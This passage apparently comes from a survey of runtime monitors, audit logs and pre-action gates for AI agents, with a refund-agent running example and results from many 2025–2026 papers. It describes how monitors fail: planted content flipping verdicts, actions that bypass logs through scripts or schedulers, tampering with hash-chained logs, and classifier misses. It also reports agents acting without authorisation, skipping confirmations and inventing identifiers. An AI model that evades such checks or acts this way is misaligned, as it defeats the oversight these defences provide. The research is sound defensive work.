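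Another way to find such errors is to translate the rule back into English and compare it with the original sentence. Palumbo and colleagues hide the source text from the model that translates the rule back, so it can't read the intended meaning into an ambiguous rule. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) sends any rule that fails the comparison to a person, with the original sentence. Back-translation can still miss a misreading that the models share. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their judge, which uses the same underlying model as the translator.

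### Data protection rules over a trace

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, wrote four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as conditions on an agent's trace. Their framework, C-Trace, labels each event with the categories of personal data it carries and the purposes it serves. The conditions are:

- Consent: before the agent processes data for a purpose that requires consent, the trace contains a consent event for that purpose.
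- Purpose limitation: every purpose is on a declared list.
- Data minimisation: a tool call carries only the categories of data that its purposes need.
- Erasure: after a person asks for erasure, no later event discloses that person's identifier.

For any person s, the erasure condition in temporal logic is G (erasure(s) → G ¬mentions(s)). For online use, C-Trace searches for the violation pattern, mentions(s) ∧ O erasure(s). The condition covers only what the agent reveals after the request, so a separate check is needed to confirm that the company deleted the data.

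Only the application's own opt-in mechanism can create a consent event. If a user writes that they agreed yesterday to receive marketing, the message enters the trace as text and does not count as consent. The developer has to decide which evidence can satisfy an obligation, because the legal text does not specify it.

Kahani and colleagues tested the conditions on four agents, for retail, air travel, healthcare and banking, using dialogues designed to provoke violations. When the labels were exact, the monitor blocked every violation and no harmless dialogues. In separate tests, they then made the monitor miss each data category with a set probability and add absent categories. The benign firing rate is the share of harmless dialogues on which the monitor reported a violation. Each range covers the four agents.

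| Labelling errors | Consent violations missed | Minimisation violations missed | Erasure violations missed | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5–10% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

The monitor missed no purpose violations at any level, because the test left the purpose labels intact. The formulas were the same in every row, so all the losses came from the labels. Kahani and colleagues also wrote the policy in Python, Rego (another rule language) and temporal logic, and the versions agreed on every trace compared. That agreement rules out many coding errors, but all the versions share one interpretation of the law.

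### A clause in three parts

Some clauses combine several kinds of obligation. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, use the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations for an army. Aircraft under the protective medical marking may not carry anything outside their medical function. In one attack, the agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. The cargo field reads "cargo", and the ammunition appears only in the free-text description. To refuse the last step, a checker has to check the aircraft's location, keep a record of its marking and read the description.

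The framework therefore splits a clause into a spatial part, a temporal part and a textual part, each with its own monitor. The spatial part covers physical places and the computer systems that a record could reach. Kekatos and colleagues keep it separate because it depends on chains of connections. They prove that no single formula in metric first-order temporal logic can decide, for networks of every size, whether a record could reach a forbidden system.

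They ran nine attacks in this setting with different parts switched on.

| Parts checked | Attacks that succeeded, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Any one part | 7 |
| Spatial and temporal | 5 |
| Temporal and textual | 4 |
| Spatial and textual | 3 |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 1 |
| All three, also blocking suspected violations | 0 |

The textual part checks descriptions and also provides the labels that the other monitors use to identify records containing patient data. The rows without it look worse partly because those monitors lose the labels. When the researchers supplied the labels from a trusted source, the spatial and temporal parts together still let three attacks through.

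Nine attacks are too few to establish a rate, and the researchers designed them against their own rules. In a larger set of randomly varied runs from the same attack families, all three parts together missed none, while the best pair missed 27.7%. The textual monitor is a fixed list of cue words, so an attacker could get past it by paraphrasing. The framework also has no obligations about the future, so it could not express R4 or a duty to get a patient to a surgeon eventually.

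The random runs also exposed an error in the rules. One rule looked up permission to share a record by the destination's security domain, while another looked it up by the partner's name. The hand-written attack on this point involved no permission, so both lookups failed and the mismatch stayed hidden. The monitor refused all 33 generated harmless runs that used a valid permission to open a connection.

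### Ambiguous and conflicting clauses

Some disagreements about a rule arise because the policy itself is ambiguous. Kahani and colleagues gave a model the text of the GDPR articles and asked it to label the violations in their test. The model agreed with their check on every erasure violation but on only 71% of the consent violations. They attribute the lower agreement to ambiguity about when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent, and describe their conditions as one reasonable reading of the law.

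Ambiguity also affects the accuracy figures for translation. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes an evaluation that accepts only the expert's intended meaning, even when other readings are plausible. One of its test requirements is not comprehensible English, so a translator could only have got it right by luck. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* instead evaluates whether each rule expresses the meaning of its source sentence, because requiring an exact match with one annotator's wording understates quality.

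Two clear clauses can also conflict. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must stop messaging customers who have asked it to delete their data. If a customer receives a refund and asks for deletion before the notice goes out, R4 requires the notice and the new rule forbids it.

Software can apply a tie-break when rules conflict. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, a rule that denies an action overrides one that allows it, so the gate would block the notice and the run would end in breach of R4. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies the highest-priority approval policy when several match an action, but somebody has to set the priorities.

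Software can also search for conflicts in advance. Xiao and colleagues test whether all the rules in a library can hold together and, if they can't, list the smallest sets that clash. The two rules on notices would pass this test, because a run in which nobody asks for deletion satisfies both. To find the conflict, a reviewer has to ask whether a customer could trigger both duties in the same run.

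Whoever is responsible for the refund policy, not the developer or the translating model, has the authority to decide whether the customer should get the notice, with legal advice if data protection law is involved. If they exempt a notice about a refund already paid from the ban on messages, the developer can add the exception to the new rule and give the policy a new version number.

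## Recording a trace that can support a verdict

A monitor checks the policy against recorded events, so a faulty record can produce a wrong verdict even when every clause and exception is written correctly. The labelling errors in the C-Trace test led to wrong verdicts in this way.

A missing entry is more dangerous than a missing field. If the log of the refund run lacks only the amount at step 5, a monitor for R3 can report the gap. But if the log omits step 5, the monitor adds up 370 euros and reports that the run stayed within the limit, without flagging the missing step.

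Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim undecidable when records needed to settle it are missing, and requires the audit to name them. Later events in the run may settle an online monitor's "inconclusive" verdict, but an undecidable claim stays undecidable until somebody finds the missing records.

### What to record for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum of twelve fields for each event. The table shows example values for the refund agent and what a checker can't decide without them. The payee rule is the earlier bank-transfer rule that flags payments to unknown accounts.

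| Field | Content in the refund example | Undecidable without it |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | When the event happened | Time limits, such as an identity check at most 15 minutes old |
| `actor` | The agent, the customer or an employee | R1 to R4, if employees can also act in the conversation |
| `tool` and `action` | `refund`, a payment | R1 to R4, because the checker can't find the refunds |
| `object` | The refund number | R4, because the checker can't match notices to refunds |
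| `recipient` | The customer who gets the money or the notice | R2 and R4 |
| `source` | Where the account number came from | The payee rule |
| `approval_id` | The approval that covers this refund | Any rule that requires approval |
| `session_id` | The run to which the event belongs | R2, R3 and R4, if the log mixes several runs |
| `state_before` and `state_after` | Customer unverified, then verified | R2, because a call to the identity check doesn't show that the check succeeded |
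| `trust_domain` | Whether the shop's own system or an outsider supplied the content | The payee rule, if outsiders can plant content |

R1 and R3 need the amount, but the schema has no field for it. A checker could work it out if the two state fields held the total refunded before and after each payment, but logging every argument and result in full is simpler. Zhao finds a similar gap in a draft internet standard for authorising agents. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient.

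For R4, the log also needs an entry that marks the end of the run.

R1 to R4 need only the order of events, but other obligations need clock times. Kekatos and colleagues wrote test logs for a rule that allows a data export only within 24 hours of consent. The monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and reported a violation for one 48 hours after it. Without timestamps, both logs would contain the same two events in the same order. The agent's software has the trace fields available when the agent calls a tool, so the researchers think recording them adds little overhead.

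### What public recordings leave out

Developers often test monitors on public recordings of agents. Kekatos and colleagues checked whether three such collections contain the necessary fields. They used 6,899 AgentDojo runs with the model GPT-4o, 483 recorded attacks from STAC in which a chain of ordinary-looking calls ends in a harmful one, and 571 agent records that R-Judge's creators labelled safe or unsafe.

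| Share of runs or records with the field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| State before and after | None | None | None |

Approvals appear in 0 of 6,899 runs, 6 of 483 and 2 of 571. If a run has no recorded approval, a monitor enforcing the rule "delete nothing without approval" reports every deletion, harmful or not. A list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts, so a test on such runs can't show whether the monitor handles history correctly.

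Each AgentDojo run contains one user message, which states the task, and the agent then works alone until the end. Adding an approval field would not help, because the user has no opportunity to approve anything. The user would need a turn after the agent has proposed something.

STAC averages 2.61 user messages per run, so users have chances to approve actions. Searching the users' words instead of the tool names raised the number of runs with a possible approval from 6 to 70, and a stricter search reduced it to 39. An approval could have mattered only if it came before the harmful step, which happened in 3 of the 483 runs.

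The researchers ran the same search on 1,980 runs from τ-bench, whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes a record. These runs average 7.08 user messages. In 1,039 of them (52.5%), the search found the user giving permission before a change, always in reply to a message in which the agent made no tool call. Since 88.7% of the runs include a change, the search found permission beforehand in about 59% of the runs with a change. In the other 41%, the agent may have skipped the confirmation, or the user may have agreed in words that the search didn't recognise.

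None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so the difference comes from the conversation, not a better log format. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a monitor catches. Kekatos and colleagues suggest a new collection that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels. A developer who wants to test an approval rule on the refund agent likewise needs test customers who can answer a proposed refund.

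### Linking an approval to one action

A user's "yes" in the log may be too vague to support a verdict. Zhao imagines a firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The approval must come through the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, and must identify the recipient and the exact file.

For one such email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server's log has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, the email breaks the policy. The chat entry shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under somebody's account.

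Another email passes because the server's record of the approval, the agent's record of the request and the mail gateway's record of the delivery contain matching details. If the shop adopted an approval rule for refunds, each approval record would have to name the refund, the customer and the amount. Otherwise the agent could use an approval for 50 euros to justify a refund of 190 euros.

### Sorting tools into kinds of action

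A checker can apply a general rule such as "no payment without approval" only if it can identify the tools that make payments. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into classes by keywords in their names and compared the result with hand-assigned labels for 54 tools. Of the classes assigned by keyword, 90% were correct (precision), and the keywords found 84% of the correct classes (recall). Recall was lowest, at 67%, for tools that send data out.

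Small errors in this step can affect whole runs. The keyword "ack", meant to find tools that acknowledge a request, also matched the end of "slack". The monitor therefore treated an invitation to the messaging service Slack as an approval and stopped reporting violations for the rest of the run. The mistake affected 595 calls before the researchers corrected it. Another keyword misclassified lookups of past transactions as payments.

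The researchers then repeated the AgentDojo test with four ways of sorting the tools. The benign firing rate ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. It was 29.3% with the keyword classes and 43.9% with the hand-assigned classes for the 54 tools. The more accurate labels raised the rate because the monitor detected risky actions it had previously missed, and the recordings contained no approvals that would have permitted them. These labels also raised the share of successful attacks detected from 70.1% to 79.9%.

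A company checking its own agent can avoid most of this guesswork. Its developers know what each tool does, so they can assign each tool's class by hand when they add it and have the software log the class with every call.

### Planted content in the record

Some of the text in a trace comes from outsiders, who may want the monitor to reach the wrong verdict. The payee rule accepts anything that looks like account data, so Kekatos and colleagues tested whether planted content could make an attacker's account look known. Without changing the agent's behaviour, the planted content reversed the verdict on 94% of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged, and on 99% of the 203 runs flagged by a similar rule for email recipients.

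The researchers then changed the condition for a known payee. Under the new rule, a value counts only if it is in the result of a lookup that the agent itself issued. Text that only looks like a lookup result doesn't count, wherever it appears. This eliminated the reversals for the attacks they tested, and the rule flagged the same numbers of successful attacks and harmless runs as before.

The new rule would not stop an attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup, or one who can forge a matching lookup in the log. The old and new rules performed identically on recordings without planted content, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the old rule's weakness. Tests of a provenance rule therefore need to include attacks on the record itself.

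R2 needs the same protection. A monitor should treat a customer as verified only if the identity tool returned a success in response to the agent's own call.

### Actions that bypass the log

A log can contain only the actions that go through the point where the software records them. Suppose the refund agent can also run code. The shop may log every call to the `refund` tool, but the code could contact the payment service directly and leave no entry.

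*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent can act and identifies which ones a check can cover from different positions. The kernel in the last row is the core of the operating system, through which programs reach files and the network. The counts leave out paths whose coverage depends on how a company sets up its system.

| Position of the check | What it can read | Paths checked, out of 15 |
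|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | Full content of the requests | 1 |
| Gateway that also handles local tool servers | Full content of the requests | 3 |
| The agent software's own permission checks | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the agent software | Argument values | 5 |
| Kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history | 13 |

Records that cover more activity show less of its content. A gateway that handles the `refund` call can read the amount and check R1. The kernel's record might show that a process connected to the payment service, but not how much it paid or for which customer. It also includes activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

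Five paths bypass checks at every position except the kernel. For example, a process may keep running after the tool call that started it has finished, or the agent may hand a job to the computer's scheduler. Combining several checks above the kernel gives more detail about the actions that pass through them, but doesn't cover these five paths.

Toyoda and colleagues also ran a fixed set of 15 actions and compared each product's log with a separate sensor in the kernel. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, allowed six actions and denied one, but the other eight bypassed it, including all seven tool calls. The 13 paths in the table are therefore an upper limit, which a product reaches only if it watches the right kernel events. The agent software's permission checks and a gateway covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. Together, the two setups would have covered 14 of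 the 15 actions, but the researchers did not test that combination.

Those 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis of the designs. "Checked" means only that an action passed a checkpoint, and the checkpoint could still have made the wrong decision.

The shop can find missing refunds without a kernel sensor by comparing the agent's log with the payment provider's list. If the list shows a payment that isn't in the log, the log has a gap. If the log shows a refund that isn't on the list, the refund never went through. Zhao requires this two-way comparison before anyone can claim that the log contains all of an agent's external actions. The comparison can't find an action that is missing from both records.

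### Tamper-evident logs

Once an event is in the log, the remaining risk is that someone changes or deletes it. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes a log in which the hash of entry i is

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, eᵢ is the entry in a fixed text format, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ joins the two. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

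Suppose an employee changes the refund at step 5 from 170 euros to 120, so that the total falls to 490. The stored hash for step 5 no longer matches the entry. If the employee recalculates that hash, the one for step 6 no longer matches, because it depends on the hash at step 5.

An employee who controls the storage could also recalculate every later hash, so that the altered chain passes the check. *AuditWeave* (2026) notes this limit and gives a remedy, which is to keep the newest hash somewhere outside the operator's control. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) does this at intervals, or signs the newest hash. The interval determines how much recent history somebody could remove without immediate detection, so the shop might send out a hash after every refund.

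Some systems arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree so that an auditor can check one entry without reading the whole log. In the system described in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), the proof for one entry in a log of 10,000 takes 448 bytes. Another kind of proof shows that the current log only adds entries to an earlier version. The auditor still needs a trustworthy copy of an earlier top hash, because an administrator with full control of the computer could rebuild the entire tree.

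A chain can also lose its newest entries and still pass the check, because the remaining links are intact. Shaw produced such losses with a database that confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Over five runs with crashes, the database lost seven decisions that the system had already sent to the agent's software, and every chain passed.

Shaw's main design saves each decision before sending it and withholds any decision it can't save. Across 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks, the system handled 155,946 requests, and none of the decisions it returned was missing from the log. Saving first slowed the system down. On Shaw's laptop, the system could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation, and at low load saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision.

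The same log contained decisions that probably never led to an action. The system recorded 287 decisions that never reached the agent's software and another 4,548 that arrived after the two-second deadline. If the refund agent used this design, a monitor for R3 that added up every permitted refund could count money the shop never paid. The log must therefore record the result of each call as well as the decision to allow it.

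Hash chains also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. A chain doesn't verify that an entry is true, either. If the mail tool returns "sent" for a notice that the mail server rejected, the chain preserves the false result.

An incomplete log can still support some verdicts. Under Zhao's rules, one authentic record of a violation is enough to contradict a claim of compliance, even if other records are missing. If the violation consists of something absent, the record that should contain it has to be complete for the relevant period. For the refund agent, this gives the following requirements:

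| | Records needed to show a breach | Records needed to show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | One refund over 200 euros | Every refund |
| R2 | One refund and all earlier identity checks | Every refund, and a successful check before it |
| R3 | Refunds that add up to more than 500 euros | Every refund |
| R4 | One refund, all later notices and the end of the run | Every refund, a later notice for each, and the end of the run |

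### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires much less detailed logs than these verdicts do. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends on what a system is for. The main duty, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market and in use.

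Article 12 sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't specify the fields for other high-risk systems, so a provider could meet the logging duty with a log that can't be used to determine whether an obligation like R4 was met.

Companies that provide high-risk systems must keep logs for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*), and so must companies that use them (European Commission, *Article 26*). A company whose auditor may ask about older runs needs to keep its logs longer, within the limits of data protection law.

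These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Texts from before the amendment, including Zhang's, give 2 August 2026 instead.

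The rules generally apply to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

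## Checking each action before it takes effect

A gate checks an agent's refund while it is still a request. A log can show that the agent should not have paid the refund, but only after the money has gone.

### How a gate handles one call

Suppose the refund agent requests a payment of 170 euros.

1. The application intercepts the call and holds it while the gate runs.
2. The gate gathers the facts it needs beyond the call itself, such as the customer's request or the result of the identity check.
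3. It evaluates the rules that apply to this tool.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, asks a person, or returns it to the model with a reason so that the model can revise it.

If the gate allows the call, the application has to execute exactly the call that the gate checked. If the amount or the account number could change after the check, the shop might pay a refund that the gate never approved.

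The second step determines which obligations the gate can check. Consider a gate without memory. It receives the tool's name and arguments, and it can look up in the customer database whether the customer is verified, but it keeps nothing from one call to the next. On the refund run, it would do the following:

| Step | Proposed action | What the gate checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify identity | No rule applies | Allow |
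| 2 | Refund 180 | 180 is at most 200; customer verified | Allow |
| 3 | Notice to the customer | No rule applies | Allow |
| 4 | Refund 190 | 190 is at most 200; customer verified | Allow |
| 5 | Refund 170 | 170 is at most 200; customer verified | Allow |
| 6 | End | Nothing, because there is no call to intercept | None |

Every decision is correct under R1 and R2, so a more accurate gate of the same kind would make the same decisions and still miss the breaches of R3 and R4.

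The main gate designs differ in whether they have memory and in how much of a single action they can inspect.

| Design | What it reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules over tool calls | Tool name, arguments and any state the developer supplies | Effects inside a script that the tool starts |
| A model as verifier | The call and part of the conversation, as text | Whether the user's words cover this action |
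| Argument-level provenance | Each argument and the source of its value | Harmful text in a field that may hold outside text |
| Operating-system enforcement | Programs, files and network connections | Changes inside a remote service |

### Rules over tool calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also respond by stopping the agent, running a predefined action or having the model reconsider. Checks can read the run so far, so a developer could write one that adds up refunds.

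Hand-written rules were tested on three kinds of agent, including a household robot and a self-driving system. The rules cut the share of dangerous instructions the robot carried out to zero in all ten hazard categories, from as high as 79% in one of them. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. With the rules, the self-driving system complied with traffic law in all eight test scenarios.

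For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the risk. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the experiment shows that the language can express such rules, but not that the rules would catch a risk nobody had described.

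*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every tool call that no rule allows. A language model writes the list of allowed calls from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For example, if the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice, the initial list allows only a search for that email. If Alice's instructions are to post a summary in Slack, the agent then needs permission to read other emails and post a message.

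An attacker can also plant text that prompts the model to propose a new permission. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, therefore compares each proposed list of permissions with the current one. A list that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, but somebody has to approve one that adds any. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the gate reduced the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another collection of attacks, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results assume a careless user who approves every added permission. When a person reviewed the permissions, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. The reduction on AgentDojo was smaller with Claude Sonnet 4, from 6.8% to 0.5%, because fewer attacks succeeded without the gate.

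GuardAgent, ShieldAgent and ToolGuard derive their checks from policy text. GuardAgent and ToolGuard produce checking code, while ShieldAgent produces rule circuits, networks of logical rules linked to the actions they govern. Wang and colleagues say GuardAgent needs manual implementation work for each new agent.

The AgentSpec paper also measured how well a model can write such checks. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, 96% of the actions that o1's rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

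### Where each argument came from

Rules that check a call's arguments don't show where a value such as an account number came from. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, track the source of each argument separately. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the text of the email but not its recipient. A gate that treats the call as a unit has to either block the legitimate email or let the page determine the recipient too.

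The PACT gate gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content. It also ranks sources by trust, with built-in constants highest, followed by the user, tool output and outside content. When the agent combines values, the result takes the lowest rank among them, so an address copied from a web page remains untrusted after passing through other tools. Before each call, the gate checks whether each argument's source is trusted enough for that argument's role.

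With correct labels, PACT made the right decision in all 17 constructed scenarios. The researchers also tested their own versions of FIDES and CaMeL, two earlier defences that judge whole calls, and each made mistakes in at least six scenarios.

PACT then ran on AgentDojo with software-assigned labels. On the three strongest of five models, it stopped all 27 attacks, and the agents completed 38% to 46% of ordinary tasks, compared with 29% to 31% under CaMeL. Without any defence, the same three models resisted 24 to 26 of the attacks and completed 46% to 60% of the tasks, so PACT stopped one to three more attacks per model and reduced task completion by 4 to 13 percentage points. For the two weaker models, security is 96.3% in the paper's text but 100% in its table.

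PACT's main weakness is that its labels can be wrong. On 20 real tools, the software assigned the correct role to 87.1% of arguments and the correct source to 77.4%. A company that labels its own tools by hand can avoid many of the role errors. PACT doesn't cover harmful text in a permitted content field or a dangerous call whose arguments all come from trusted sources. On the refund run, it would allow all three payments if the account number came from the customer's own record, because it checks where arguments come from and doesn't add up the payments.

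### Enforcement in the operating system

A gate on tool calls can miss a commit that a coding agent makes from inside a script. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the kernel, where the commit is visible however the agent starts it.

One study examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. Of the 1,361 policy statements in these files, 29% concern a single operating-system event, such as deleting a file. Another 16% depend on several events, such as "Run the full test suite before committing", and 81% of the projects have at least one statement of this kind. The remaining statements concern the contents of files, or matters such as how the agent should explain its reasoning.

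ActPlane's test-suite rule permits a commit only if the tests have passed since the last code change. The system can block an operation before it runs, end the offending process, or only notify the agent. Ending the process is not strictly a gate, because it happens after the operation, but it can limit the damage.

In a test with 38 rules and 190 recorded runs, ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three checks on tool calls detected 34% to 40%. The test favours ActPlane because the forbidden act is hidden in a script or another file in two thirds of the violating runs. All the systems performed similarly on direct violations. ActPlane's detection rate rose to 94.7% after the model that wrote the rules revised them once in response to the misses.

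A version of ActPlane that blocked actions without explaining why detected almost as many violations (75.4%), but the agent then complied in only 31.4% of those cases, compared with 97.7% when it received a reason. However, ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 compliant runs when it gave reasons, compared with one when it didn't. Most of the 18 errors came from rules that were too broad.

ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. In a test on 361 workplace tasks, it stopped 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes but also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were already safe. Some of the 28 outcomes it missed were changes inside a remote service, and the refund agent's payments also happen inside one.

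### Approval classifiers in coding agents

The most widely used gates are probably in commercial coding agents, where a second model approves commands that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes one.

Many actions skip the classifier. The agent can always read files, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can review and undo those edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a fast filter, which makes a yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags a call, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

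The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. But the classifier also can't determine whether the agent looked up an identifier or invented it. With the refund agent, the classifier could see that the agent had called the identity check, but not whether the check had succeeded.

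| | Harmless calls blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is much better established. At that rate, if errors were independent, 33% of harmless 100-call sessions would have at least one wrongly blocked call.

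In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this judgement with pairs of cases that have the same operation but different authorisation. Results varied widely among three guard models, which judged both versions correctly in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs.

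BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. The test was designed to be hard, so these rates do not contradict Anthropic's. The published rates also imply that earlier rules let through 51 of the 115 missed actions before they reached the classifier, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

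#### Comparison with human approval

A gate's error rate has to be compared with that of whoever would otherwise decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful in their own projects.

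In the same report, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 720 planted-instruction attacks on each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's equivalent. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no gate, so this test reveals little about what auto mode adds.

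Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

OpenAI's Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and reviews only those that need access outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews these actions in place of the user. With this agent, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. It approves around 99% of the requests it receives, but that figure doesn't show how many of the approved requests were dangerous, so it doesn't measure the reviewer's accuracy.

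### The Verifier Tax

These tests mostly count actions. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what a gate does to the whole task. In 2,970 runs on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, they compared three designs:

- an agent that calls tools directly;
- an agent with a planner and a verifier that applies general checks to each action;
- the same agent with the domain's policy rules added to the verifier's prompt.

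Each run used the same small open model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, for every role. When the verifier rejected an action, it gave a reason, and the agent could try again. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepted the last proposal anyway.

An audit program then searched each run for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer, acting without explicit confirmation, and using invented identifiers. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent completed the task and the audit found no violation. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of tasks completed, then the share completed safely.

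| Model and domain | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy rules | Tokens compared with no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% | 2.7–2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% | 2.0–2.2 times |

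Safe success never exceeded 5.3%, although the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals in retail. Sah and colleagues call the added tokens and conversation length the "verifier tax".

#### How both results can be true

Blocking a wrong action does not complete the task. The agents completed at most 28.7% of tasks under any design, so even a perfect verifier could not have raised safe success above that. One violation that gets through also disqualifies the whole run, however many others the verifier stopped.

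The verifier and the audit also apply different standards. The verifier's prompt requires it to approve calls to tools that search for data. In one of the paper's examples, a customer declines to give personal details, and the agent calls the search tool with an invented name, "John Doe", and an invented postcode, 12345. The search succeeds, and the agent completes the task. A verifier that followed its prompt would approve this search, but the audit counts it as a violation. According to the paper, invented identifiers account for over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures in retail.

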